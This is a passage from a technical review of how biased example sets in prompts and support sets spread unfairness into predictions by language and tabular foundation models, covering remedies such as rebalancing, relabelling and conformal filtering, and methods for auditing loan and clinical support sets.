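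It is also unclear why the past cases helped. The researchers did not compare them with similar patients whose outcomes the model had predicted correctly, so the benefit could come from seeing any similar patient, from seeing a past mistake, or from the note about bias. In one published case, the model lowered an Asian man's predicted risk of death from 55% to 45%. Its stated reason was a tendency to overestimate risk for non-White patients, so the adjustment was based on race. If the man was very ill, the lower estimate could harm him.

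A simple instruction to be fair widened the gap between White and Black patients from 5.8 to 7.4 points and slightly lowered overall performance.

Death is a more reliable label than cost because the hospital doesn't have to judge whether a patient died. A similar system that retrieved past decisions, such as which patients doctors referred to a specialist, could repeat those doctors' biases, especially if it also matched patients by race and sex.

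### Clinical table models and patient groups

Tabular foundation models are often used in medicine because many clinical datasets are small. The developers' report on *TabPFN-2.5* (2025) lists 100 published applications across industries, including diagnosing kidney disease and prostate cancer and predicting tuberculosis treatment outcomes. *Retrieval-aligned Tabular Foundation Models Enable Robust Clinical Risk Prediction* (2026) lists further uses, such as predicting pre-eclampsia and sleep apnoea.

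These models don't always predict better than older methods. In *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026), TabICL scored 0.904 on heart disease and XGBoost 0.885, but XGBoost did better on two intensive-care datasets, scoring 0.819 to TabICL's 0.800 on one and 0.792 to 0.771 on the other. Such averages can hide large differences between groups of patients.

Clinical researchers sometimes compare a model's performance across subgroups, but not always the ones that matter for fairness. *Prognostic prediction of pulmonary neuroendocrine carcinoma using a transformer-based artificial intelligence model* (2026), a study of lung cancer, compared types of tumour. TabPFN's predictions were generally better for low-grade tumours than for some of the more aggressive ones. This is useful to a doctor, but it doesn't show whether the model works equally well for men and women.

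*Accelerometry-Derived Digital Biomarkers for Cardiometabolic Risk* (2026) used TabPFN v2 to predict health measurements, giving each prediction a range meant to contain the true value for 90% of people. The researchers checked how often it did so within each demographic group and concluded that a 90% rate overall is not enough to establish fairness. For example, if the ranges contain the true value for 72% of a group that makes up a tenth of patients, and for 92% of everyone else, the overall rate is still 90%. The results come from a single split of the data and don't show whether the example set caused any differences between groups.

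To find that out, researchers would need to change the labels of one patient group in a clinical support set and measure how the predictions change. No such study appears to exist for current table models. In the closest test of these models, Liu and colleagues removed part of a subgroup from heart-disease data, which changed who was in the support set but not how patients were labelled.

A hospital could easily misread the fairness ratings that do exist. *A Comparative Framework for Evaluating Foundation Models on Tabular Data* (Lotfian Delouee, In 't Veld and Schut, 2026) rates models for two medical uses. All eight models in its ranking for iron-deficiency screening, including TabPFN-2.5, TabICL and TabDPT, got 90% for fairness. The researchers state clearly that they based the ratings on documented design features rather than tests on patients. Each fairness score starts at 10 and loses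 one point if the model lacks the relevant safeguard, so a model with no fairness safeguards gets 9 out of 10.

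## Trials of selecting, balancing and altering the examples

A lender or hospital that cannot retrain a model can still change its support set. It can adjust how many examples come from each group, alter their labels or features, or include only certain rows. Recasens and colleagues tried such remedies on synthetic data, with uneven results, and other researchers have tried them on direct predictions about people.

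### Changing how many examples come from each group

Hu, Liu and Du (2024), in *Strategic Demonstration Selection for Improved Fairness in LLM In-Context Learning*, proposed taking every example from the minority group. They gave GPT-3.5 eight people from the Adult dataset as examples and tested it on 512 others, split equally between men and women and between high and low earners. The table gives averages over five random draws of examples, with gaps in percentage points. The equalized odds gap is the larger of the differences between groups in true positive rate and false positive rate.

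| Examples in the prompt | Accuracy | Demographic parity gap | Equalized odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 22.3 | 32.0 |
| Men and women equally, half of them high earners | 73.1% | 16.9 | 18.8 |
| Women only, half of them high earners | 73.3% | 15.8 | 18.6 |
| Women only, all with the same income label | 72.3% | 15.6 | 19.1 |

Most of the large improvement in fairness that Hu and colleagues attribute to minority examples came from having examples at all. Using equal numbers of men and women reduced the parity gap by 5.4 points, and using only women reduced it by another 1.1. The gap ranged from 14.5 to 18.0 points depending on which women were in the prompt. The published standard errors are too small because Hu and colleagues divided by the number of draws instead of its square root. With the usual formula, the 1.1-point advantage is only about one and a half standard errors.

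Results for other models varied. On the Taiwanese credit-card data, GPT-4-turbo's gap between men and women fell from 29.7 points without examples to 5.5 when the examples included equal numbers of men and women, and to 4.7 when they included only women. On the Adult dataset, Claude 3 Sonnet's gap rose from 6.3 points without examples to 10.9 with two men and two women as examples, and to 14.5 with four women.

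*LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* (April 2026) retests these strategies with GPT-4o-mini, 16 examples and a test set with the natural mix of people. On the Adult dataset, the gap between men and women was 15.2 points when all the examples were women, 15.6 when there were equal numbers of women and men, and 14.5 when the examples were random, so choosing examples by sex had no advantage over choosing them at random.

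Kenfack and colleagues tested group balancing on tabular models in 2025, before they built FairTFM. They removed rows at random from the larger group until both groups were the same size, then gave the remaining rows to TabPFNv2. The parity gap changed by less than one point in all eight datasets. On income data from Alabama, it fell from 14.2 to 14.1 points.

They infer that under-representation alone does not explain the gaps and that historical or measurement bias probably contributes. The inference is reasonable, but the test was weak for most of these datasets because census samples already have similar numbers of men and women. Real differences in income could also produce a gap that balancing would not change.

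### Why equal numbers leave unfair decisions in place

Balancing can work when the labels are right. In the earlier example with 80 fairly labelled people from group A and only 5 from group B, the Bayesian predictor gave approval rates of 74% and 56%. If the lender adds 75 fair decisions about group B, both rates become 74%. If it instead removes 75 people from group A, both become 56%, which closes the gap only by making the predictions for group A worse.

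The invented lender's files already contain 100 applicants from each group, so balancing the groups changes nothing. The lender could also balance the labels by drawing 20 approvals and 20 refusals from each group. Both groups would then have the same approval rate in the support set.

Some of the bias would remain, because refusals in group B are more often mistaken. Suppose the officers approved only people who would repay. Their 80 refusals in group B then include 40 people who would have repaid, so about 10 of the 20 group B refusals in the new support set are mistakes. The set therefore has about 30 creditworthy members of group B, and officers approved 20 of them. A model that can recognize good payers would give creditworthy applicants a 67% chance of approval in group B and 100% in group A. Since 60% of each group would repay, the average predicted approval rate is 40% for group B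 and 60% for group A. Balancing both groups and labels would reduce the parity gap from 40 points to 20.

### Changing the labels

Hu and colleagues also asked which part of an example produces the benefit. Their results suggest that it comes from correct income labels, although they concluded that it does not. They took one sample of eight women, half of them high earners, and changed four labels so that all eight had the same one. In a separate test, they kept the correct labels and described the women as men.

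| The eight examples | Accuracy | True positive rate, women | True positive rate, men | Equal opportunity gap | Parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women, correct labels | 74.8% | 61.7% | 74.2% | 12.5 | 14.5 |
| Women, all given one label | 73.8% | 55.5% | 73.4% | 18.0 | 17.2 |
| Women, all given the other label | 69.9% | 35.9% | 58.6% | 22.7 | 18.0 |
| The same women described as men | 76.2% | 60.9% | 79.7% | 18.8 | 22.7 |

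The paper is inconsistent about which of the two relabelled sets had only high-earner labels. Either way, false labels widened both gaps, and in one case the model missed far more high-earning women. False labels affected the equal opportunity gap more than the stated sex did, but they affected the parity gap less.

When the eight examples were men, false labels had a less clear effect. They left the parity gap at 20.3 points in one case and reduced it to 16.0 in the other, while the true positive rates of both sexes fell. Hu and colleagues based their conclusion on this inconsistency. The inconsistency shows that false labels don't reliably improve fairness, but it doesn't show that correct labels contribute nothing. The test also can't separate the effect of wrong labels from the effect of having only one label in the prompt, and it used only one draw each of women and men.

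Cherepanova, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Improving LLM Group Fairness on Tabular Data via In-Context Learning*, used example labels to steer predictions. For each person, they searched for similar people of the same sex and labelled them with the model's own zero-shot predictions. They varied the share of examples with a positive label, testing six shares from 10% to 100% for women and six for men. With Llama 3 8B on the Adult dataset, as the share of high earners in women's prompts rose, the model predicted high incomes for women more often, until their rate exceeded the men's. Random examples produced no such trend.

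The method uses bias propagation as a remedy. The parity ratio is the lower group's rate of positive predictions divided by the higher group's, so 1 means equal rates. For Mistral-7B on the Adult dataset, the ratio rose from 0.36 to 0.93 and accuracy fell from 83% to 80%. For Mixtral-8x7B, the ratio rose from 0.51 to 0.91 and accuracy fell from 79% to 76%.

These ratios would probably be lower for new people, because Cherepanova and her co-authors chose from the 36 combinations of shares those that gave nearly equal rates on the test set itself. Equal rates can also come with unequal errors. On income data from New York, Mistral-7B's parity ratio rose from 0.86 to 0.99 with no loss of accuracy, but its equalized odds ratio, which compares error rates on the same scale, fell from 0.89 to 0.59.

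Replacing the recorded labels with the model's own predictions removes past officers' bias from the prompt but adds the model's. Correcting the officers' mistakes would require finding the 40 creditworthy people in group B whom they refused and changing their labels to approvals.

Changing labels can close the parity gap in the examples and still leave many labels wrong. If the lender turned 40 of group B's 80 refusals into approvals at random, both groups would have a 60% approval rate, but only about half of the changes would be correct. In group B, 67% of creditworthy people and 50% of those who would default would then be labeled as approved, compared with 100% and 0% in group A.

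To find the right 40, the lender needs information that doesn't come from the officers. Repayment records would be best. A lender can collect them for people it would normally refuse by lending without scoring, as Kreditech did with 1,967 loans, but more borrowers will default. Sometimes the files already contain a better label, as when Obermeyer and colleagues replaced medical costs with the number of chronic conditions. A second reviewer could also decide old cases again without seeing the applicant's group, though proxies in the file might still reveal it. Yao and colleagues used a model for this second review.

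### Removing correlations from the features

Instead of changing labels, Kenfack and colleagues tried to make the features less informative about group. They used an established method called correlation removal, which replaces each feature $z$ with

$$z^* = z - w\,(s - \bar{s}).$$

Here $s$ is the person's group, coded 0 or 1, $\bar{s}$ is its average, and $w$ is the difference between the two groups' averages for that feature. The new feature has the same average in both groups, so it is uncorrelated with group.

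The method made TabPFNv2's predictions less fair on the Alabama income data. The parity gap between men and women grew from 14.2 points to 26.8, and the equal opportunity gap from 5.5 to 27.4. To find out why, the researchers had the model predict people's sex from the other columns. It was right for 77% of people with the original features and 100% with the corrected ones. After the correction, it identified the sensitive attribute perfectly in all eight datasets.

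For example, suppose a table lists working hours in whole numbers for equal numbers of men and women, and the men work 6.4 hours a week more on average. Correlation removal subtracts 3.2 hours from every man's figure and adds 3.2 to every woman's, so a 40-hour week becomes 36.8 for a man and 43.2 for a woman. The averages now match, but every man's figure ends in .8 and every woman's in .2, so the corrected hours reveal each person's sex even though the sex column has been deleted. TabPFN can use this pattern, but a linear model can't.

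The parity gap did not always widen when TabPFN could identify the group. On CelebA, where the task is to predict whether people rated a face as attractive, TabPFN could identify everyone's sex, but the gap shrank from 14.5 to 13.2 points.

Kenfack and colleagues partly solved this by transforming only the support set and leaving new cases unchanged. TabPFN's accuracy at predicting sex in the Alabama data then fell to 54%, and its income predictions became fairer than with the original features. This version also doesn't require knowing each new applicant's group. But it compares new applicants' original figures with past applicants' altered ones, which could cause new errors.

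### Keeping only rows whose group is hard to guess

The most successful remedy in the same study leaves every feature and label unchanged, and decides only which rows to admit. The idea is that a model can't easily learn to use group membership from people whose group is hard to infer. To find such people, Kenfack and his co-authors used conformal prediction, a method that turns a classifier's probabilities into sets of plausible answers:

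1. They set aside 20% of the data and used half of it to train a classifier. For each person, it gives a probability $\hat{p}$ of belonging to group 1 rather than group 0.
2. On the other half, they calculated the error $|s - \hat{p}|$ for each person, where $s$ is the person's true group.
3. They found the threshold $\tau$ that 95% of these errors do not exceed.
4. For each row that might enter the support set, they listed the plausible groups. Group 1 is plausible if $1 - \hat{p} \le \tau$, and group 0 if $\hat{p} \le \tau$.
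5. They kept the row only if both groups were plausible.

For example, if $\tau$ is 0.8, the support set keeps only people whose $\hat{p}$ is between 0.2 and 0.8. As long as new rows come from the same population as the rows set aside, the list will include the true group at least 95% of the time.

The table compares TabPFNv2's results using an ordinary support set with its results using one that TabPFN had filtered in this way. The groups are defined by sex in the census and CelebA data and by age in German Credit.

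| Dataset | Accuracy, before / after | Parity gap, before / after | Equal opportunity gap, before / after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 85.7% / 82.1% | 17.0 / 5.5 | 8.8 / 3.9 |
| Income in Alabama | 80.8% / 80.1% | 14.2 / 8.9 | 5.5 / 3.3 |
| CelebA | 80.6% / 79.9% | 14.5 / 10.0 | 12.0 / 3.5 |
| Commute over 20 minutes | 70.5% / 70.0% | 9.8 / 8.3 | 8.1 / 6.7 |
| German Credit | 74.8% / 74.0% | 5.1 / 4.7 | 5.9 / 5.2 |
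| Public health insurance | 84.7% / 81.6% | 1.8 / 2.1 | 5.1 / 7.8 |

The filter worked best where the gap was large. On health insurance, where the parity gap was already below 2 points, it reduced accuracy by 3 points and made both gaps slightly larger.

The 3.7-point loss of accuracy on Adult cut TabPFN's advantage over predicting a low income for everyone from about 10 points to 6. Some loss is unavoidable, because men and women in Adult have different incomes and a model that predicts high incomes at equal rates for both must get some of them wrong. Kenfack and colleagues attribute the loss mainly to the smaller number of examples.

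A check on the Alabama data supports their explanation of why the filter helps. TabPFN could identify the sex of 77% of people from an ordinary support set but only 51% from a filtered one, about the same as guessing. On a task about who had recently moved house, TabPFN could identify the sex of 68% of people even after filtering, and the filter hardly changed the parity gap.

The filter has a setting, $\epsilon$, which is 0.05 when the threshold, $\tau$, covers 95% of errors. According to the paper, a smaller $\epsilon$ removes more rows and makes predictions fairer. Its formulas imply the opposite, because a smaller $\epsilon$ raises $\tau$ and so keeps more rows. Counting the remaining rows is more reliable than following the paper's advice.

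The filter removes people whose records are most typical of one group. In Adult, these probably include most people listed as a husband or wife. The support set then has few examples that resemble them, and average accuracy wouldn't show whether the model's predictions for them had become worse. The filter also doesn't correct unfair labels. If the invented lender used it, some unfair refusals of group B would stay in the support set and lower the predictions for similar applicants from both groups.

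Kenfack and colleagues obtained similar fairness with TabICL and TabDPT when they used the same filter. Without it, none of the three models was consistently the fairest, even though TabDPT was trained on real tables. Varying the support set from 100 to 5,000 rows had little effect. The fairness gaps grew slightly up to about 700 rows and then levelled off.

### Searching for examples that give fairer predictions

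A curator can also let a program search for good examples. Hu and colleagues built one that divides the training data by sex and income and uses clustering to pick 160 varied candidates. It then tries sets of candidates in GPT-3.5's prompt and scores each set on 60 other people for accuracy and fairness. Over ten rounds, candidates from successful sets become more likely to be selected again. With eight high-scoring women as examples, the parity gap on Adult was 6.6 points and accuracy was 77.9%, better than any random selection. With high-scoring examples of both sexes, the gap was 14.1 points.

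Bhaila, Van and colleagues (2024), in *Fair In-Context Learning via Latent Concept Variables*, developed a method called FairICL that builds on the idea that a prompt works by pointing the model to a hidden concept. It has four steps:

1. A program creates synthetic people from the Adult data. It picks an income label at random, then fills in features such as education and occupation from real people with that label. It chooses sex at random, so sex has no connection with income, and adds features such as marital status to match the sex.
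2. The researchers add ten new tokens to LLaMA-2-7B's vocabulary and train only those tokens. Placed at the start of a prompt, they should help the model predict income for both real and synthetic people.
3. They rank each real person by how strongly that person's record leads the model to predict the new tokens.
4. For each new case, they draw four examples at random from the top 100.

The examples describe real people and use their real labels. The synthetic people only influence which examples the method selects. The final prompt doesn't include the trained tokens, so the chosen examples also work in other models. The table shows results for the larger LLaMA-2-13B, with gaps in percentage points.

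| Choice of four examples | Accuracy | Parity gap | Equal opportunity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 76.0% | 14 | 11 |
| Equal numbers of each sex and income label | 74.6% | 13 | 10 |
| Equal numbers, plus an instruction to be fair | 76.2% | 20 | 15 |
| Top-ranked, without the synthetic people | 77.5% | 16 | 12 |
| FairICL | 75.7% | 8 | 3 |

The difference between the last two rows supports the explanation by Bhaila and colleagues, because the only change was to add people whose sex had no connection with income. When the program generated these people by choosing every feature at random, the examples it selected gave LLaMA-2-7B a gap of 1 point, but accuracy was 58.6%, compared with 68.5% for ordinary FairICL. The study covers only one dataset, and its test set had equal numbers of high and low earners.

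### Retrieving similar patients

Many systems choose the past cases that most resemble the new one. Li and colleagues examined how this affects patient groups when the model Qwen2.5-VL-7B detects glaucoma from photographs of the eye. Their alternative, FADS, sorts past cases into 64 clusters and keeps those where group and diagnosis are nearly independent. It then takes the two cases most similar to the new one from those clusters for each combination of group and diagnosis.

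The table shows results with eight examples. A gap is the difference, in percentage points, between the highest and lowest prediction accuracy among the groups.

| Choice of examples | Accuracy | Gap by sex | Gap by race | Gap by ethnicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.9% | 5.1 | 11.3 | 13.2 |
| Random | 65.0% | 4.1 | 5.6 | 8.5 |
| Most similar | 65.3% | 3.2 | 4.2 | 15.0 |
| One from each of eight clusters | 64.7% | 1.8 | 3.6 | 12.7 |
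| FADS | 66.4% | 3.7 | 7.1 | 6.4 |

Using similar cases as examples produced the widest accuracy gap between ethnic groups. Li and colleagues attribute this to demographic imbalance in the selected examples. They measured imbalance as the difference between the largest and smallest groups' shares of the examples, and its correlation with the accuracy gap was 0.67.

The correlation is weak evidence that imbalance causes the gap. It seems to rest on nine points, one for each combination of three selection methods and three attributes. Most of it arises because ethnicity had both the most imbalanced examples and the widest gaps, whatever the method. Within ethnicity, the pattern disappears. Random examples were the most imbalanced, at 86 points compared with 82 for similar ones, yet they produced a much smaller gap.

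Most of the imbalance therefore came from the pool of past patients, not from retrieval. Retrieval can still leave a group out of a particular prompt. In one published case, 75% of the patients retrieved as similar to a White man were men, and none were Black.

The ethnicity gaps are also uncertain. The imbalance figures imply that the smallest ethnic group made up less than about 7% of the pool. If the test set of 1,000 patients had a similar mix, it included fewer than 70 people from that group, and the accuracy measured on them has a standard error of almost 6 percentage points.

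The paper gives two different race gaps for FADS with eight examples. The gap is 7.1 points in the main results, the widest of the four selection methods, but 4.2 in a later comparison of prompts with four and eight examples, where it is the narrowest. Someone probably shifted the labels by a row, because the later figures for FADS are identical to the main results for similar cases, and the later figures for similar cases are identical to the main results for random ones. If the main results are right, FADS had the smallest ethnicity gap but a wider race gap than choosing patients at random.

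### Curated examples against conventional methods

Most of the prompt studies compared one way of choosing examples with another. *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* also compares such approaches with older methods, which correct the training data, the training process or the finished predictions of ordinary classifiers. It tests eight ways of choosing or altering 16 examples for GPT-4o-mini against eight older methods, each applied to four kinds of classifier.

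The conventional methods' average parity gap was 48% smaller and their accuracy 11% higher in relative terms. They were significantly better in 13 of 18 comparisons of fairness and 20 of 24 comparisons of predictive performance. The table averages the published results over the six tasks from Adult, COMPAS and the Taiwanese credit data. "Search" refers to the program by Hu and colleagues.

| Method | Accuracy | Parity gap |
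|---|---|---|
| No examples | 73% | 23.7 |
| Random examples | 68% | 16.5 |
| Flipped labels | 62% | 15.9 |
| Equal groups and labels | 70% | 16.1 |
| Disadvantaged group only, balanced labels | 68% | 16.1 |
| Disadvantaged group only, favourable labels | 71% | 18.7 |
| Search, equal groups and labels | 69% | 8.3 |
| Search, disadvantaged group only, balanced labels | 70% | 17.8 |
| Search, disadvantaged group only, favourable labels | 72% | 8.6 |
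| Conventional methods, average of eight | 76% | 7.6 |

Without a search, no method of choosing examples did much better than random selection. Two of the searched sets came close to the conventional methods on fairness, but with lower accuracy. Much of their advantage comes from the COMPAS results by race, where their F1 was only about 0.50, so the model may have given most defendants the same prediction. The version that had worked best for Hu and colleagues, which used only women and balanced labels, had a 22-point gap between men and women on Adult, the largest of the eight.

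These results are worse partly because of the test set. The earlier prompt studies often used balanced ones, which tend to make gaps look smaller. When the 2026 researchers ran the eight remedies on Adult, the average parity gap between men and women was 7.4 points with a balanced test set and 16.2 with the natural mix.

This comparison needs some care for the parity gap, because a perfectly accurate model would have no gap on a balanced test set but a gap of about 20 points on the natural mix, where about 31% of the men and 11% of the women are high earners. The equal opportunity gap, which is measured only among actual high earners, hardly changed, at 9.3 points on the balanced set and 8.9 on the natural one. On Adult by race, however, it rose from 9.0 to 17.2 points.

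The outcome was the same with stronger language models. Averaged over GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-v3.2 and Qwen3-Max-Thinking, the eight remedies gave a parity gap of 21 points between men and women on Adult and an accuracy of 77%. The conventional methods gave a gap of 11 points and an accuracy of 83%. For GPT-5, the remedies lowered accuracy on average, from 83% without examples to 75% with them.

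The conventional methods learned from the whole training set, while each prompt included examples of only 16 people. When the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-7B on the whole set, in most cases after applying a conventional correction, the average parity gap was about 9 points and accuracy was 77%. The shortage of examples therefore seems to explain much of the difference.

Table models don't have that limitation, but the comparison did not include them. Results on Adult can be compared across the two studies, but only roughly, because they split the data differently. TabPFNv2 with the filtered support set was 82.1% accurate, with a parity gap of 5.5 points and an equal opportunity gap of 3.9. The conventional method with the most similar parity gap trains a classifier against an adversary that predicts people's sex. It was 84.1% accurate, with a parity gap of 4.8 points and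 an equal opportunity gap of 21.8.

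## Auditing a support set and tracing a disparity to it

Before repairing its support set, a lender needs to know whether the set is causing the gap. This is easier to test with in-context learning than with ordinary training, because an auditor can change the examples and rerun the model without retraining it.

### From counting rows to fitting a slope

The auditor first counts the rows for each group and each combination of groups, such as older women, and records the share with a favourable label. The invented lender has 100 rows from each group, with approval rates of 60% and 20%. These counts can't show whether the labels are fair. In the hospital data that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, Black patients had slightly higher average costs than White patients, but the difference was too small to reflect how much sicker they were. The auditor therefore also needs to find out what the label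 measures and who decided it.

Next, the auditor has the model predict the same test cases three times: with no examples, with the real support set and with a matched neutral set. Only language models can do the no-example run, because table models need examples to predict anything. The neutral set should differ from the real one only in the bias under study. The auditor can build it by pairing an approved member of group A with a refused member of group B who has a similar income and loan, then swapping their decisions. After 20 such swaps, the lender's files show a 40% approval rate for each group, though the new labels aren't necessarily correct. The files still contain 80 approvals, so majority-label bias affects both sets equally.

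Swapping fewer pairs creates the intermediate gaps needed to measure the propagation slope, which Recasens and colleagues estimated for synthetic records. Each swap reduces the gap in the examples by 2 points, so 0, 5, 10, 15 and 20 swaps give gaps of 40, 30, 20, 10 and 0. Suppose the gaps in the model's predictions are then 26, 20, 16, 10 and 5 points. A least-squares line through these results has a slope of 0.52 and an intercept of 5, so each extra point of gap in the examples adds about half a point to the gap in the predictions. With neutral examples, a gap of 5 points would remain because of the model's prior or real differences between the applicants. The auditor should plot the five results before relying on the slope, since a single jump can produce the same slope as a steady rise.

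The auditor should repeat all of this with the examples in different orders. *DETAIL*, a 2024 study of how individual examples affect predictions, put one mislabelled example at different places among 20. Accuracy was much higher when that example was near the beginning or end of the prompt than when it was in the middle. By contrast, *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (Biloš, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) found that the table models TabPFNv2, TabICLv2 and Mitra give essentially the same predictions in any row order, but none of their designs guarantees the same result when the classes are renumbered. For these models, an auditor can shuffle the class codes and the columns.

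If the support set is a sample from a larger file, the auditor should also draw it several times and measure the gap for each draw. If the gap has a standard deviation of 5 points across draws, its average over ten draws has a standard error of 1.6 points. Adding test cases would not reduce the uncertainty that comes from which examples are drawn.

### Can the model tell who belongs to which group?

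To look for proxies, the auditor can have a strong classifier predict the group column from the remaining features. The features must be in exactly the form the audited model receives. Correlation removal, for example, looked successful when tested with a linear model, but it let TabPFN identify everyone's sex.

A model that could infer the group may still not use it. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) offers a template for testing whether it does, although the paper studies written explanations of predictions rather than the predictions themselves. Its prompts state a person's protected attributes, hide them, or swap one for a different value. In a loan audit, a gap that persists when the prompt hides the group must come from the other features. If swapping the stated group changes the decision for an otherwise identical applicant, the model is responding to the group itself.

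Counting these changed decisions can reveal unequal treatment that doesn't show up in the gap between groups. Suppose stating the other group turns 10 of 100 approvals into refusals and 10 refusals into approvals. The approval rate stays the same, but the stated group decided the outcome for 20 people. *Does Thinking Help Fairness?* (2026) compares language models with and without step-by-step reasoning across nine combinations of model and dataset. Reasoning widened the gap between groups in four, narrowed it in four and hardly changed it in one, but the rate of changed decisions rose in all nine, by 1.6 to 12.2 percentage points. A swap test can still miss bias that acts through the postcode and other proxies, because it leaves them unchanged.

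### How many test cases an audit needs

Suppose a model approves 50% of group A and 40% of group B. To have an 80% chance of finding this difference statistically significant at the usual 5% level, an auditor needs about

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\big[0.5 \times 0.5 + 0.4 \times 0.6\big]}{(0.5 - 0.4)^2} \approx 384$$

test cases per group. The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% level and the 80% chance. A slightly more exact formula gives 388, so about 390 is a safe figure. Halving the difference to 5 points roughly quadruples the number, to about 1,560.

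Many experiments on in-context learning were much smaller. The skin-cancer test in *BiasICL* had 52 people per group, so the smallest difference an auditor could reliably detect is about 27 percentage points when rates are near 50%.

Measuring the equal opportunity gap takes more test cases, because only people who would repay count towards it. If 60% of each group would repay, the auditor needs 650 test cases per group to include 390 such people. If group B makes up 5% of applicants, a random sample would need 13,000 applicants to include 650 of its members, so the auditor should sample group B separately.

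Comparing two support sets can take fewer test cases if both sets are tested on the same people. Suppose that replacing the real set with the neutral one changes 15% of group B's predictions from refusal to approval and 5% the other way, while 5% of group A's change in each direction. The gap in approval rates shrinks by 10 percentage points, and detecting this takes about 230 test cases per group. Using different people for each support set would take almost 800 per group for each set.

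### Biased labels in the test data

An auditor usually takes test cases from the same records as the support set, so the test labels have the same bias. At the invented lender, 60 people in each group would repay. The officers approved all 60 in group A but only 20 in group B, and they approved no one who would not repay. The table compares a model that copies the officers perfectly with one that approves exactly the people who would repay.

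| Model | Scored against | True positive rate, A / B | False positive rate, A / B | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the officers | Officers' decisions | 100% / 100% | 0% / 0% | 100% |
| Copies the officers | Repayment | 100% / 33% | 0% / 0% | 80% |
| Approves everyone who would repay | Officers' decisions | 100% / 100% | 0% / 50% | 80% |
| Approves everyone who would repay | Repayment | 100% / 100% | 0% / 0% | 100% |

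The copier approves only a third of the creditworthy people in group B, but its 67-point equal opportunity gap disappears when the officers' decisions serve as the correct answers. Those biased labels also turn the fair model's 40 extra approvals in group B into errors, which gives it a false positive rate of 50% for that group and lowers its accuracy to 80%. A lender choosing between the two models on these scores would pick the copier.

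Ordinary repayment records don't solve the problem, because the lender has them only for the 80 people the officers approved. All 80 repaid and the copier approves all 80, so the equal opportunity gap among them is zero again. The lender needs outcomes for people the officers would have refused, for example from loans made without scoring. A few dozen such loans per group would be enough to detect a gap of 67 points. Detecting a gap of 10 points would take about 650 loans per group, of which 260 would default.

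Some measures don't depend on the test labels. The copier's demographic parity gap is 40 points whichever labels the auditor uses, although this figure alone can't show how much of the gap is unfair. Fitting the propagation slope also requires only predictions and group membership, so it is one of the few tests of copied bias that a lender can run on its existing files.

### Removing one example at a time

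A lender that has traced a gap to its support set may want to know which past cases are responsible. Attribution methods score each example by its effect on a measured output. Most published versions measure accuracy, prediction error or the probability of the model's original answer. An auditor could measure the gap between groups instead.

The simplest method is leave-one-out, which removes one example at a time, predicts the test cases again and records the change. With $n$ examples, this takes $n+1$ runs over the test set. Rundel, Kobialka and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Machine Learning for TabPFN*, point out that this is practical for TabPFN because removing a row requires no retraining. Large tables still need a lot of computation, since the amount per run grows with the square of the number of rows.

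Leave-one-out works poorly when many examples carry the same information. Suppose a model predicts each group's past approval rate. Removing one of the 80 refusals in group B raises the rate from 20/100 to 20/99, or by 0.2 percentage points. Adding up this change for 40 refusals gives 8 points, but removing all 40 together raises the rate to 20/60, or by 13 points. The effect of removing one example is also too small to detect with a few hundred test cases. An auditor will usually learn more by removing meaningful sets of examples, such as all the decisions made by one officer or at one branch.

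Experiments confirm that redundancy weakens leave-one-out tests. *Cited but Unused* (2026) examines whether a language model's claim came from documents in its input or from its memory. Across six models, leave-one-out had an AUROC of only 0.54 to 0.67, where 0.5 is chance. Removing one document changed little when the model could get the same fact from another document or from memory.

Newer methods estimate leave-one-out scores with less computation. *AttriBoT* (2024) collects several shortcuts, such as running a smaller model in place of the large one, though smaller models gave less faithful scores. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (Liaw, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) proves that the number of runs need not grow with the length of the prompt, although halving the permitted error roughly doubles it. The proof assumes that the model's output changes smoothly enough as parts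 of the input fade out. The experiments used only a small task and a model with 1 billion parameters. The method also requires access to the model's internal calculations, so a lender that uses a model through a commercial service couldn't apply it.

### Shapley values

Shapley values, which come from game theory, handle redundant examples better than leave-one-out does. Suppose a prompt contains two nearly identical unfair refusals, and either one is enough to widen the gap by 20 points. Leave-one-out gives both a score of zero, because removing one leaves the other in the prompt. To calculate Shapley values, the auditor adds the examples one at a time, records each change in the gap, and averages each example's changes over all possible orders. Whichever refusal is added first widens the gap by 20 points and the other adds nothing, so each gets a value of 10.

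An exact calculation considers every subset of the examples, or about a million subsets for 20 examples. In *DemoShapley* (2024), Xie, Luo and colleagues instead sample random orders. For each order, they start with no examples, add one at a time and record the change in accuracy on a separate set of labelled cases. With 16 examples, 100 orders and 100 labelled cases, this would take about 160,000 predictions. A variant, Beta-DemoShapley, gives more weight to changes in accuracy while the prompt is still short.

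The scores do reflect accuracy. With Llama 3, prompts built from high-scoring Adult records gave an accuracy of 79.7%, and prompts built from low-scoring ones gave 47.5%. The method was less effective at finding wrong labels. In a test with GPT-3.5, the researchers flipped the labels of 10 out of 100 Adult records. The 20 lowest-scoring records included 5 of those 10, compared with 2 expected by chance.

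*DemoShapley* is the only one of these attribution studies that also tests for group disparities. The researchers varied how much more often one sex had a high income in the examples, and tested GPT-3.5 on people whose incomes did not differ by sex. The table shows parity gaps, in percentage points, with 16 examples chosen by each of five scoring methods. CondAcc scores an example by the average accuracy of prompts that include it, and Influence subtracts from that the average accuracy of prompts that don't.

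| Scoring method | No gap in the examples | Gap of 50 points | Gap of 100 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DemoShapley | 2.9 | 11.2 | 14.6 |
| Beta-DemoShapley | 2.7 | 12.3 | 11.0 |
| CondAcc | 5.9 | 11.4 | 16.8 |
| Influence | 6.8 | 12.0 | 17.2 |
| Leave-one-out | 13.6 | 15.8 | 15.6 |

For four of the methods, the propagation slope is about 0.1, so GPT-3.5 copied only a small part of the bias. Xie and colleagues conclude that their methods consistently reduce bias, but most of the advantage is in the first column. With a gap of 50 points in the examples, DemoShapley and CondAcc have almost the same result. With a gap of 100, DemoShapley's equalized odds gap was 16.4 points, slightly larger than leave-one-out's 16.0. The comparison also leaves out randomly chosen examples.

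All five methods scored examples by accuracy, so the test doesn't show whether any of them can identify the examples that cause a gap. To test that, researchers would have to score each example by its effect on the gap, remove the ones that widen it most, and check whether the gap shrinks more than when examples are removed at random.

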